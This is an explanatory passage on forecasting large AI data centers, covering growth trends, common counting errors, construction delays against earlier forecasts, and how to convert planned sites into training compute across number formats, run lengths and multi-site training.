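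The record for IT power has grown more slowly than the record for computing capacity, mainly because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. Record IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to a September analysis by Epoch AI. The two growth rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites rose about 40% a year.

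Computing capacity per megawatt also rises within a single site as newer chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives about 750 H100e per megawatt for the first 16 buildings, which use Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and about 1,050 for the next 14, which should get the newer Trainium3. The projection for Hyperion is about 2,500. Scaling up today's computing capacity by planned megawatts alone will therefore underestimate the capacity of the sites of 2028.

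Neither doubling time is precise. When the researchers varied their data at random within its likely errors, estimated growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. One of the records has already changed. As of June, Meta's Prometheus held the record, with 760,000 H100e in late May, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) put the site at 536,000 in October.

#### The lull until late 2027

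In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has since grown by a third and should reach about 1.8 million H100e in early 2027. The next site to pass it would be Google's Goodnight in Texas, with 2 million in October 2027. The seven-month trend predicts about 4 million by then, twice what the largest site would have.

The lull applies only to the largest single site. Total capacity can keep growing throughout it, because companies are expanding many smaller sites, and they will still be training models in 2027 on the chips that arrived in 2026.

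The June projections had the record returning to its trend around the start of 2028, when the site QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would open with 3.5 million H100e and Hyperion with 3.7 million. Fairwater Wisconsin leads the November ranking of planned sites with 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle (1,925), Stargate New Mexico (1,750), Hyperion (1,632) and Colossus 2 (1,531).

The lists differ partly because the June list ranks sites by computing capacity and the November list ranks them by power. New Carlisle will have almost 300 MW more than Hyperion but less than half as many H100e. The June analysis also stopped in April 2028, a month before the last nine buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin should open. With those buildings, Fairwater would have 4.5 million H100e and lead Hyperion in both computing capacity and power.

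The estimates have changed too. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) cut its estimate for that site to 2.25 million H100e and 1,133 MW in November, well short of the top five by power. Hyperion's projection rose to 4.1 million in September. The return to trend now depends mostly on Hyperion, and even that site would be somewhat below the trend line, which reaches about 5 million at the start of 2028.

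Hyperion and Fairwater are both now below the roughly 5 million that forecasters expected of each a year earlier. At 4.5 million, Fairwater would be only three times as large as Colossus 2 is today.

### Common counting errors

People often compare IT power with facility power by mistake. In March 2026, Abilene had 206 MW of IT power but 288 MW of facility power, according to Epoch AI. A general summary by Epoch AI listed New Carlisle at "about 1.1 GW" when its IT power was 910 MW. Someone who compared the 910 MW with the 1,037 MW in the November ranking would think the site had shrunk, when it had gained 127 MW.

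The same mistake can make a revised plan look worse than it is. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power for the Wisconsin site by late 2027, equal to between 2.4 and 2.75 GW of IT power. The current figure is 2.263 GW of IT power, a reduction of between 4% and 18%. Comparing it directly with the 3.3 GW would suggest a cut of almost a third. The average electricity use of these sites is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity.

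A site can open at a fraction of its final size, so another error is to count its full planned capacity from the day it opens. Abilene began operating in September 2025 with one building of 103 MW, an eighth of what it had 13 months later. Fairwater Wisconsin opened in April 2026 with about 10% of the H100e it should eventually have. A forecaster who counted the planned total from the opening date would have the full site running two years early.

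The third common error is to count a site twice, once under the company that owns the chips and again under the company that uses them. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) names QTS as the builder, Microsoft as the owner of the chips, and OpenAI as a likely user, so three companies could include the site in their totals. OpenAI uses or probably uses 1,829 MW of operational IT power at Abilene and the two Fairwater sites. A forecaster who adds up separate lists for OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle would count that power twice and get 3,658 MW.

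The data published with the June analysis include a leftover row named "TEST for cooling quantities" that repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site, so adding up every row counts Omaha twice.

Listing each site once, under its user, avoids double counting and helps estimate how large a model one company can train. But users are harder to identify than owners. In the database's field guide, 86 of 96 sites have a named owner and 71 have a named user. Labels distinguish confident entries from speculative ones.

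When several companies share a site, outsiders seldom know how they divide it. OpenAI uses or probably uses four of the sites in the table, and its share of their planned IT power could be from 2.6 GW to 5.5 GW. The low figure includes only Abilene and New Mexico. The high figure adds the two Fairwater sites and assumes that Microsoft keeps none of their power for itself.

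## Judging whether the sites will open on time

Most of the capacity counted so far has not opened yet, and its opening dates are forecasts. Epoch AI published several such forecasts in November 2025 that can now be compared with later data. For the five sites due to reach 1 GW in 2026, the typical forecast was about four months too early.

### How long a gigawatt takes

The range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW was itself largely a projection. When Epoch AI published it, the largest sites had about 400 MW of IT power running. Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing or construction until facility power reaches 1 GW, even if the campus is unfinished.

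At the fast end of the range, xAI projected that Colossus 2 would take 12 months. The site's timeline shows land clearing in late February 2025 and more than 1 GW of facility power by mid-June 2026, so it took just under 16 months. xAI started beside an existing building and supplied its own electricity from gas turbines, which it put just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. It also added a large battery installation. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and their power supply, lists about 1,140 MW of turbines committed by one rental company, two-thirds of that company's order book.

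New Carlisle took about 25 months from the first clearing in February 2024, or 18 months if construction started in September 2024, as DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports. At Abilene, the builder Crusoe started on the first two buildings in September 2024, and the site probably passed 1 GW 26 months later, around the start of November 2026.

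Fairwater Wisconsin is among the slower sites to build. Crews began clearing land in July 2023, and Epoch AI expects the second building to open in February 2027. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, that opening will take the site past 1 GW 3.6 years after clearing began. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in early 2025.

Prometheus has an even longer build time, at four years and nine months from the first land clearing on Epoch AI's timeline to a projected 1 GW in January 2027. It began as a conventional data center, and GlobeSt (2026) reports that Meta turned it into an AI site only in early 2025, about two years before the projected date. A long build time can therefore result from a change of plan as well as from slow construction.

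### The forecasts of November 2025

The table compares each forecast with Epoch AI's later figure for the same milestone. The 1 GW dates use Epoch AI's default ratios for facility power, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others.

| Site and milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Later figure | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 1 GW facility power | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW facility power | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
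| Fairwater Atlanta, borderline 1 GW facility power | March 2026 | Complete in June 2026 at about 0.9 GW | 3 months, and slightly short |
| Prometheus, 1 GW facility power | May 2026 | January 2027 (projected) | 8 months |
| Abilene, 1 GW facility power | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, 1.4 million H100e | 2026 | November 2026 | None |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month |
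| Fairwater Wisconsin, complete | September 2027 | May 2028 (projected) | 8 months |
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 | January 2028 (projected) | None so far |

The median slip for the five 1 GW forecasts is four months. The forecasts looked only two to eight months ahead, and the typical site took about twice as long as expected to reach 1 GW. All five should have been at or near 1 GW by the end of July 2026, but only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed it. Counting at most 1 GW per site, the five had about 4 GW of the expected 5 GW, or 80%.

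The Prometheus row is the least certain. If Meta's cooling is efficient enough for a factor of 1.2, the site won't reach 1 GW of facility power until July 2027, 14 months later than forecast.

The forecasts would look much less accurate if compared with the dates when sites reach 1 GW of IT power. New Carlisle would be nine months late and Prometheus 26 months late, while Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta would never reach 1 GW because their planned totals are lower. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says Epoch AI's timeline shows when sites reach 1 GW of IT power, but the November forecasts were for facility power.

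According to the same newsletter, SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected it to be the first to reach 1 GW. The table compares Epoch AI's forecasts with Epoch AI's own later estimates, so another tracker might find different delays.

Some of those later estimates are also unconfirmed forecasts. In June, Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would be complete on November 1. Its *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the database, recorded the increase on exactly that day. The March date for New Carlisle is also an estimate, based on how long earlier buildings took. The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because the company's own filing gave the power of its chips.

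Unconfirmed dates have tended to move later. In its June data, Epoch AI expected the next two buildings at New Carlisle to open within two weeks. It now expects them to open in October, after adding four months for commissioning and unfinished cooling units. The June data also showed Prometheus reaching about 1 million H100e by October 2026, but that date has since moved to July 2027. Colossus 2 was an exception, reaching 1.1 million H100e about two weeks early.

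#### What companies call operational

Company statements are even harder to check because "operational" can mean several things. DataCenterNews reported that Amazon's campus at New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI's researchers then published a satellite image that suggested only 350 MW of cooling capacity.

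Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in April 2026 that Fairwater Wisconsin was "going live ahead of schedule". The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that the company hadn't said whether the site was already running any work. Nadella's claim is compatible with the one-month slip in the table, which is measured against Epoch AI's schedule. A year earlier, Microsoft had expected to finish the first buildings and prepare them for operation by late 2026, so the first one was early by the company's own schedule.

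Meta promised that its Prometheus data center would reach 1 GW in 2026, Economy Middle East reported. Based on Epoch AI's figures, it will miss that deadline by a couple of weeks if Meta meant facility power, or by a year and a half if Meta meant IT power.

### How firm the promises are

The contracts behind a site help show how likely it is to open. Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI is among the weakest evidence. Nvidia pays in stages, as OpenAI adds each gigawatt, so the announcement doesn't commit either company to the full 10 GW.

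A signed lease is firmer because the tenant owes rent. Abilene has a chain of leases. According to *OpenAI*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory, Crusoe built eight buildings on land owned by the developer Lancium and leased them to Oracle, which runs them for OpenAI. Each company in the chain loses money if the next one fails to pay. Anthropic has a similar obligation at SpaceXAI's sites, where Cleanview lists it as a customer for $1.25 billion a month through 2029.

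Power contracts can be binding too. Meta's and Google's sites in New Albany, Ohio, are subject to a utility tariff that makes customers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. This discourages what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers", projects that ask utilities for power without firm plans to build.

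Orders for chips and turbines are better evidence that a company will have the capacity somewhere than that a particular campus will open on time.

#### Projects cut or moved in 2026

A site's planned user can change even after construction begins. Epoch AI gives the example of Abilene, where OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion. Epoch AI's June data list the expansion under Microsoft, with about 740,000 H100e due in September 2027 and about 1.5 million by November. The world's expected capacity hardly changed, but a forecaster who still counted the expansion for OpenAI would overestimate OpenAI's planned capacity by about 1.5 million H100e.

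Fairwater Wisconsin has kept the same owner, but a new design has replaced its original second phase. The last nine buildings belong to that design, and the latest completion date assumes that they will take an average of two years. Baxtel reports that Microsoft got permission for 15 additional buildings in January 2026.

Epoch AI made its largest recent cut on October 30, when it lowered its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids by 39%. The log doesn't show that QTS or its probable tenant, Meta, decided to build less. The site is also late. In June, Epoch AI expected nearly 1 million H100e to be running there by mid-November, but none were running at the end of November.

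Local opposition has stopped some projects at an earlier stage. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on a proposed Amazon data center because of unanswered questions. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, banned future data centers. Such a ban can prevent an expansion, but it doesn't remove a site already under construction. Another Stargate site, in Michigan, has also met local resistance.

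### What causes the delays

#### Electricity

Prometheus, Meta's Ohio site, is the clearest example of a power delay, because Meta could put up buildings there faster than it could supply them with power. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that the first five buildings took two to three years each, while Meta expected its large weatherproof tents to take less than a year. Five tents in the northern part of the site had complete roofs by January 2026 but still had no power in August, because the gas plant for them wasn't running.

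Epoch AI used infrared drone video to work out which of Prometheus's southern tents were in use. The video suggested that about 139 MW of the 200 MW of turbines at the adjacent power plant were running, and it showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents. Both observations pointed to about two-thirds of full capacity. Epoch AI had previously counted some tents as open too early. Its June data put Prometheus at 680,000 H100e in mid-May, while the corrected timeline puts it at 419,000 then.

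The last six northern tents have the longest wait for power. They looked finished in August 2026, but the power plant meant for them isn't due until the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI calls its July 2028 date for these tents conservative, so Meta may find electricity for them sooner. If it doesn't, they will be idle for almost two years.

Hyperion may have the same problem. In April 2026, two of its buildings had finished roofs and their cooling was at an advanced stage. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete, unless power or cooling is missing. That would have been September 2026, but it projects January 2028, based on a Meta blog post and an assumption that the date matches the completion of three gas turbines. The Next Web reports that the local utility has since raised the number of planned gas plants from three to ten. The ten plants are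 for a much larger campus, so the increase doesn't mean the first phase will be late.

On-site generation was supposed to avoid the wait for a grid connection, and at Colossus 2 it mostly did. OpenAI's partners are attempting it on a larger scale, with 6.8 GW of their own generation under construction, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. At Abilene, thousands of people working around the clock put up the first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. The remaining six took up to another 14 months to open, so the first two were a poor guide to the whole site.

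Late buildings can delay a site even when electricity isn't the limit, as happened at Fairwater Wisconsin. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand near the site in 2026, four times the IT power that had opened there.

#### Chips

A chip shortage is hard to see from outside because a building with empty racks looks finished. It also may not delay the opening, since a company waiting for a new generation of chips can install an older one and open the site on time with less computing capacity.

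Epoch AI's revision of its estimate for QTS Cedar Rapids shows how much computing capacity a site could lose if Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, were delayed. Epoch AI cut the expected number of Rubin chips from about 325,000 to 197,000 and added 202,000 of the older B300 chips. This lowered the site's expected computing capacity by 39%, with no recorded change in power or opening date. The log doesn't include a reason for the revision, so the revision is not evidence that Rubin is late.

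More chips eventually require more factory capacity. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for equipment delivery. A new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years, so companies can't relieve a 2027 shortage by ordering one in 2026.

#### Money

Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing capacity. But in June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow, or find partners.

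Meta brought outside investors into Hyperion in October 2025, when it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, with total development costs of up to $27 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Outside money lets a company spend more on construction than it earns, but later phases then depend on whether the investors still expect a return. This risk is greater for sites due in 2028 than for sites due in early 2027, for which companies have already bought much of the equipment.

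### Why larger investments may take longer

Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues more generally that each step up in computing capacity takes longer than the last. It defines lead time as the period from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, so it includes more than construction. A small project can rent chips immediately. As projects get larger, they have to buy chips, then build somewhere to put them, and eventually pay for power plants and chip factories.

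| Main constraint | Investment by the AI company | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Less than $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Constructing a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
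| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay concludes that lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in computing capacity. It also assumes that returns are too uncertain for investors to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, so they will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the product, and then decide whether to continue. Longer waits therefore delay each later decision.

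OpenAI's hardware was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a trend that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, the essay's estimate is around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding the extra lead time once would delay the cluster by less than two years. The delay is about five years because the waits accumulate.

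xAI's two Memphis sites fit the rule surprisingly well. It built Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e, in 122 days, and needed almost 16 months for 1.1 million at Colossus 2. That is 11 times the capacity for about a year of extra time. It is only one pair of sites, and from a company known for building unusually fast.

The assumption about investors has been less accurate. Meta began clearing land for Hyperion in December 2024, long before it could see what Prometheus would earn, and has since committed more than $50 billion to the campus. Companies are starting the next site before they have results from the last. If they continue, a longer lead time will delay each site but won't add to the delay of the next.

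Epoch AI raises some objections to its own argument. Investors might learn to predict returns from tests of a model, without waiting for sales. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as an emergency could speed up construction. A very large site can open in phases, which is why Epoch AI puts the largest data centers near the low end of its range. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might grow by only four months per factor of ten "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is about a year.

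The essay used Hyperion as an example of a long wait, with more than 1.5 GW expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects 1.6 GW by early 2028. If that projection holds, the lead-time argument will have been too pessimistic about one of its main examples. Meta's public target was 2 GW by 2030.

The argument also applies to a company's total computing capacity more than to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years even if construction slowed, because companies could use a larger share of their chips for training.

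### A rule for discounting a planned date

The record is short, but it supports a simple adjustment:

1. Check what the date refers to. If it is the date when construction should finish, add six months. Epoch AI does this with Texas building permits, to allow for installing and testing the equipment.
2. If the site depends on a power plant that isn't running yet, use the plant's date if it is later.
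3. Add four months if the resulting date is less than a year away, and eight months if it is further off.
4. If the forecast assumes a new generation of chips, calculate the computing capacity a second time with the previous generation.

The four-month figure is the median slip for the 1 GW forecasts, and a cautious forecaster could use eight months, the longest slip among them. The eight-month figure for later dates is much less certain because it comes from Fairwater Wisconsin alone, and Microsoft hasn't finished that site. Hyperion's date hasn't moved.

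Under this rule, Colossus 2 would reach 1.8 million H100e in June 2027 instead of February. Hyperion's first phase would open in September 2028, and the last nine buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2029. Epoch AI has already delayed the Fairwater date once, so adding another eight months may be too much.

When adding up many sites, reducing the total capacity expected on a given date can be easier than moving each site's opening date. With record IT power growing 2.3-fold a year, a four-month delay leaves 76% of the forecast power, close to the 80% that the five sites had in July 2026. For computing capacity, which grows 3.3-fold a year, the same delay leaves about 67% of the forecast, and an eight-month delay leaves about 45%. Applying both the later date and the percentage would count the same delay twice.

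## Converting a data center into training compute

After allowing for delays, a forecaster has a number of chips, or a number of megawatts to run them, that should be available on a certain date. Multiplying four numbers turns that into training compute, just as for a released model:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilization × run length (seconds)

A company may not yet have chosen the number format or length of a future training run, so a forecast of the run's compute is partly a guess about how the company will use its chips.

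### The four factors

The number of chips comes from a company's statements or from the site's IT power. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, that number could refer to GPUs or to compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Each rack holds 72 GPUs with two dies each, or 144 dies in total, and each die has a peak speed of 2.5e15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the speed of one die gives half the actual peak speed.

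Manufacturers list a chip's peak speed in their data sheets, but Nvidia normally gives it "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the figure by skipping arithmetic on numbers that are zero. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because, as far as its researchers know, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

Utilization is always below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data from their memory or from other chips, and a failed part can stop the run. Epoch AI has found utilization between 17% and 55% in past training runs, with GPT-4 at about 34%. Forecasters mostly assume 30% or 40%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) used 40%. Utilization may be lower in very large runs because, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, they have to split their calculations into smaller pieces, which can leave chips waiting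 for memory.

A site's average power use can't stand in for utilization, because a chip can draw plenty of power while it waits for data.

| Factor | Value in the examples below | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | From the site's power or H100e | Up to 1.5 times higher or lower |
| Peak speed of a GB200 die | 2.5e15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 1.25e15 (16-bit) to 2.5e15 (8-bit) |
| Utilization | 40% | 30% to 40%; past runs 17% to 55% |
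| Run length | 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds | 90 to 260 days |

### One gigawatt of GB200 racks

Suppose a site has 1 GW of IT power and 800,000 GB200 compute dies. Its training compute over 90 days is:

- 800,000 dies × 2.5e15 FLOP/s = 2e21 FLOP/s at peak
- 2e21 × 0.4 = 8e20 FLOP/s in practice
- 8e20 × 7.8 million seconds = about 6e27 FLOP

This is 12 times the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

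The estimate of 800,000 dies is conservative. It implies that each rack needs 180 kW, including its share of the networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes 132 kW per rack plus 10% for other computing equipment, which would allow about 990,000 dies. If the gigawatt is facility power, the same assumptions allow only about 735,000.

Stargate Abilene is close to this example. Its 1,019,000 H100e have a combined peak speed of 2e21 FLOP/s, although the site has only 824 MW of IT power. The whole site could therefore perform about 6e27 FLOP in 90 days.

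With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilization, the 800,000 dies would perform 2.3e27 FLOP in the same time. With 990,000 dies, 8-bit numbers and a 180-day run, the total would be 1.5e28. One gigawatt could thus provide about 5 to 31 times Grok 4's training compute.

### The largest planned sites

When outsiders already have an estimate in H100e, they don't need to know the site's power. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 3.7 million H100e for Meta's Hyperion, the most of any site in its forecast to April 2028. At an H100's 16-bit speed, a 90-day run on all of it would perform:

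3.7 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = about 1.2e28 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers doubles this, and training for 180 days doubles it again. The table also includes Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI now projects will have 4.5 million H100e.

| Format and run length | 3.7 million H100e | Multiple of Grok 4 | 4.5 million H100e | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 90 days | 1.15e28 FLOP | 23 | 1.4e28 FLOP | 28 |
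| 8-bit, 90 days | 2.3e28 FLOP | 46 | 2.8e28 FLOP | 56 |
| 8-bit, 180 days | 4.6e28 FLOP | 92 | 5.6e28 FLOP | 112 |

The largest planned site can exceed a factor of 100 only if the company uses 8-bit numbers, trains for half a year, and gives the whole site to one model. The company is unlikely to give one model the whole site, because it also needs chips for customers, experiments and other models. At 30% utilization, even Fairwater's highest ratio falls to 84. The 5.6e28 FLOP would be 43 times the 1.3e27 FLOP guessed for Mythos 5.

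Comparing a site's hardware with that used for a past training run requires no assumptions about format, utilization or run length. According to a note in Epoch AI's guide to data centers, xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100e. Hyperion, at 3.7 million, would have 37 times as much hardware, and Fairwater 45 times as much. Training a model with 100 times Grok 4's compute at either site would therefore require another factor of 2.2 to 2.7 from longer training, a faster format or better utilization.

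### Number formats

An H100 or GB200 can do twice as many operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in BF16, the more precise 16-bit format usually used for training. A given model needs the same number of operations in either format, so a developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 can train the same model on the same data in about half the time, or use the time saved to train a larger one.

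BF16 and FP8 totals need adjusting before they can be compared. If a company trained its old model in BF16 and will train the next one in FP8, half of the increase in FLOP comes from better hardware or longer training, and the other half from less precise arithmetic on the same hardware.

The change in number format doubles the result, so a 46-fold increase in operations would be a 23-fold increase at constant precision. Both figures are correct, but only the 23-fold increase measures what the company gained from chips and time.

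The number format used to train Grok 4 is hard to infer from its training compute, because both BF16 and FP8 imply a plausible training time. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days to perform 5e26 FLOP in BF16, or 72 days in FP8. If xAI used FP8, the 16-bit row in the table understates what the future site could do, since a company is unlikely to go back to the slower format. If xAI used BF16, part of the gain in the 8-bit rows comes from the change of format rather than from new data centers.

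The simplest solution is to use the same format for both runs. Lee used 16-bit speed for Microsoft's sites to match GPT-4's training. The choice of format also affects growth rates. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned AI supercomputers became 2.7 times faster each year, but 3.0 times faster when they counted the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats each system offered.

In practice, FP8 may provide less than a twofold gain, because memory and network links don't speed up with the arithmetic and developers keep some steps in 16 bits. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run, for example, does most of its arithmetic in FP8 but uses BF16 to add up the changes to the model.

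#### Rubin and compute per watt

Pilz and colleagues found that compute per watt at the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, a rate that doubles it in about two and a half years. They measured compute at 16-bit precision and included the power used for cooling. Almost all of the gain came from better chips, because the rest of the data center was already fairly efficient.

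The sites due in 2028 show a similar improvement. Fairwater Wisconsin's first two buildings should have about 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and the next nine about 2,400. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* projects that another Wisconsin site will have 2.6 million H100e on 902 MW by late 2028, or about 2,900 per megawatt, more than twice the figure for Abilene.

Nvidia's Rubin generation can explain gains of this size. A Rubin die has a peak speed of about 8.75e15 FLOP/s in FP8, 3.5 times that of a GB200 die, but a Rubin rack needs more power. At 225 kW per rack plus 10% for networking, 1 GW of IT power would hold about 580,000 Rubin dies, with a combined peak speed of 5.1e21 FLOP/s. Under the assumptions of the GB200 example, they would perform 1.6e28 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 6e27 for the GB200 dies.

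Nearly all of this gain is in FP8, and in BF16 a gigawatt of Rubin is barely faster than a gigawatt of GB200. Rubin's FP8 speed is about 4.4 times its BF16 speed, whereas the ratio was 2 for earlier Nvidia chips.

The H100e unit does not show this difference because it measures 8-bit speed. Halving a site's 8-bit speed gives the correct 16-bit speed for H100s and GB200s, but for Rubin it gives more than twice the correct speed. If all 3.7 million H100e in the earlier example were Rubin chips, a 90-day BF16 run would perform about 5e27 FLOP, or 10 times Grok 4's training compute instead of 23 times. The FP8 rows would stay the same. A forecast of very large runs in 2028 therefore depends on FP8 training more than the usual factor of two suggests, although companies that buy Rubin will have a strong reason to train in FP8.

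### Run length

Training for longer increases compute without new chips. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate comes from 38 models that were each among the five largest by training compute when they appeared.

Longer training runs help explain why training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance. Pilz and colleagues cite 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute for the largest models, while the performance of the leading company supercomputers grew about 3-fold a year, leaving a factor of 1.4 a year that faster machines don't explain. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, a 100-fold increase in training compute would take about 4.2 years instead of 3.2.

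#### The nine-month argument

Training runs can't keep getting longer forever, because a company that starts early commits itself to the chips and methods available at the time. A rival that starts later has less time to train before the same release date but can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI calculates that the best length is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

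A simple formula reproduces the 8.6 months. Let L be the length of the run in years and r the rate at which hardware and algorithms together improve. For a fixed budget and release date, the useful compute is proportional to:

L × e^(−rL)

A longer run increases the first factor but shrinks the second, because the company has to start with older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that each year, better algorithms make a unit of compute three times as useful and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing speed, for a combined improvement of 4.05-fold a year. So r = ln(4.05) = 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

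#### How well the argument holds up

According to the formula, a run of six months or a full year gets 94% of what a run of the best length, nine months, would get. There is therefore little reason to treat nine months as a hard limit, and a company with a good reason to train for a year would lose little by doing so.

A 90-day run gets only 66% of the maximum useful compute, so companies have an incentive to train for longer. But doubling the run to 180 days increases useful compute only about 1.4-fold, because a company that has to meet a release date must start three months earlier with worse technology. In the table of planned sites, the same change doubles the compute, which is correct for the number of operations but overstates the benefit to such a company.

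The result also depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. If algorithms improve twofold a year, the best length for a training run is 12 months. If they improve sixfold, it is less than 6 months. Both rates are within Epoch AI's interval.

Unlike the company in the formula, a company with a finished data center has already bought its chips and won't replace them a few months later, so waiting gains it only better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, its best run length is about 11 months.

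A company with a much larger site about to open has the opposite incentive. Fairwater Wisconsin is due to grow from 889,000 to 4.5 million H100e in May 2028. A nine-month run on the first two buildings would take about 53 days on the complete site. If Microsoft or OpenAI started that run at any time in the seven months before the expansion, it would finish later than one started on the full site on opening day, unless the company could move it onto the new chips partway through. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during training "with engineering effort", so it leaves growing budgets out of its main calculation. If developers couldn't do this, the best runs would be shorter.

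The evidence that training runs are approaching nine months is mixed. If the trend reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, a typical frontier run in May 2026 should have taken about six months. But GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days in 2022, and Epoch AI describes 100 days as typical of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3 (released in 2025). These well-known runs show almost no increase in length. They are only a few cases, and the trend was fitted to 38 models, but they are a reason to calculate with 90 days as well as 180. A run of 260 days is possible and is a sensible upper bound.

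### Training across several sites

A company without enough chips in one place can train a model across several sites. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of training data. From that share, the site calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to improve the model. The sites then combine their gradients, apply the same update to every copy, and go on to the next batch.

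With data parallelism, sites have to exchange a gradient value for every parameter after every batch, but they don't have to send each other the training data. Developers can also split a model by layer or divide a single calculation among many chips. Epoch AI's design uses those two methods only within each data center and uses only data parallelism between sites.

#### The bandwidth it takes

Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW training run would require if it were spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens for about 100 days.

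The calculation has four steps:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training takes about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each update.
3. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million gigabits.
4. A connection of 6 petabits per second sends this in about 190 milliseconds. The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.

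The exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time for each update. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the training run would take at most five extra days. The connection would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers, excluding chips.

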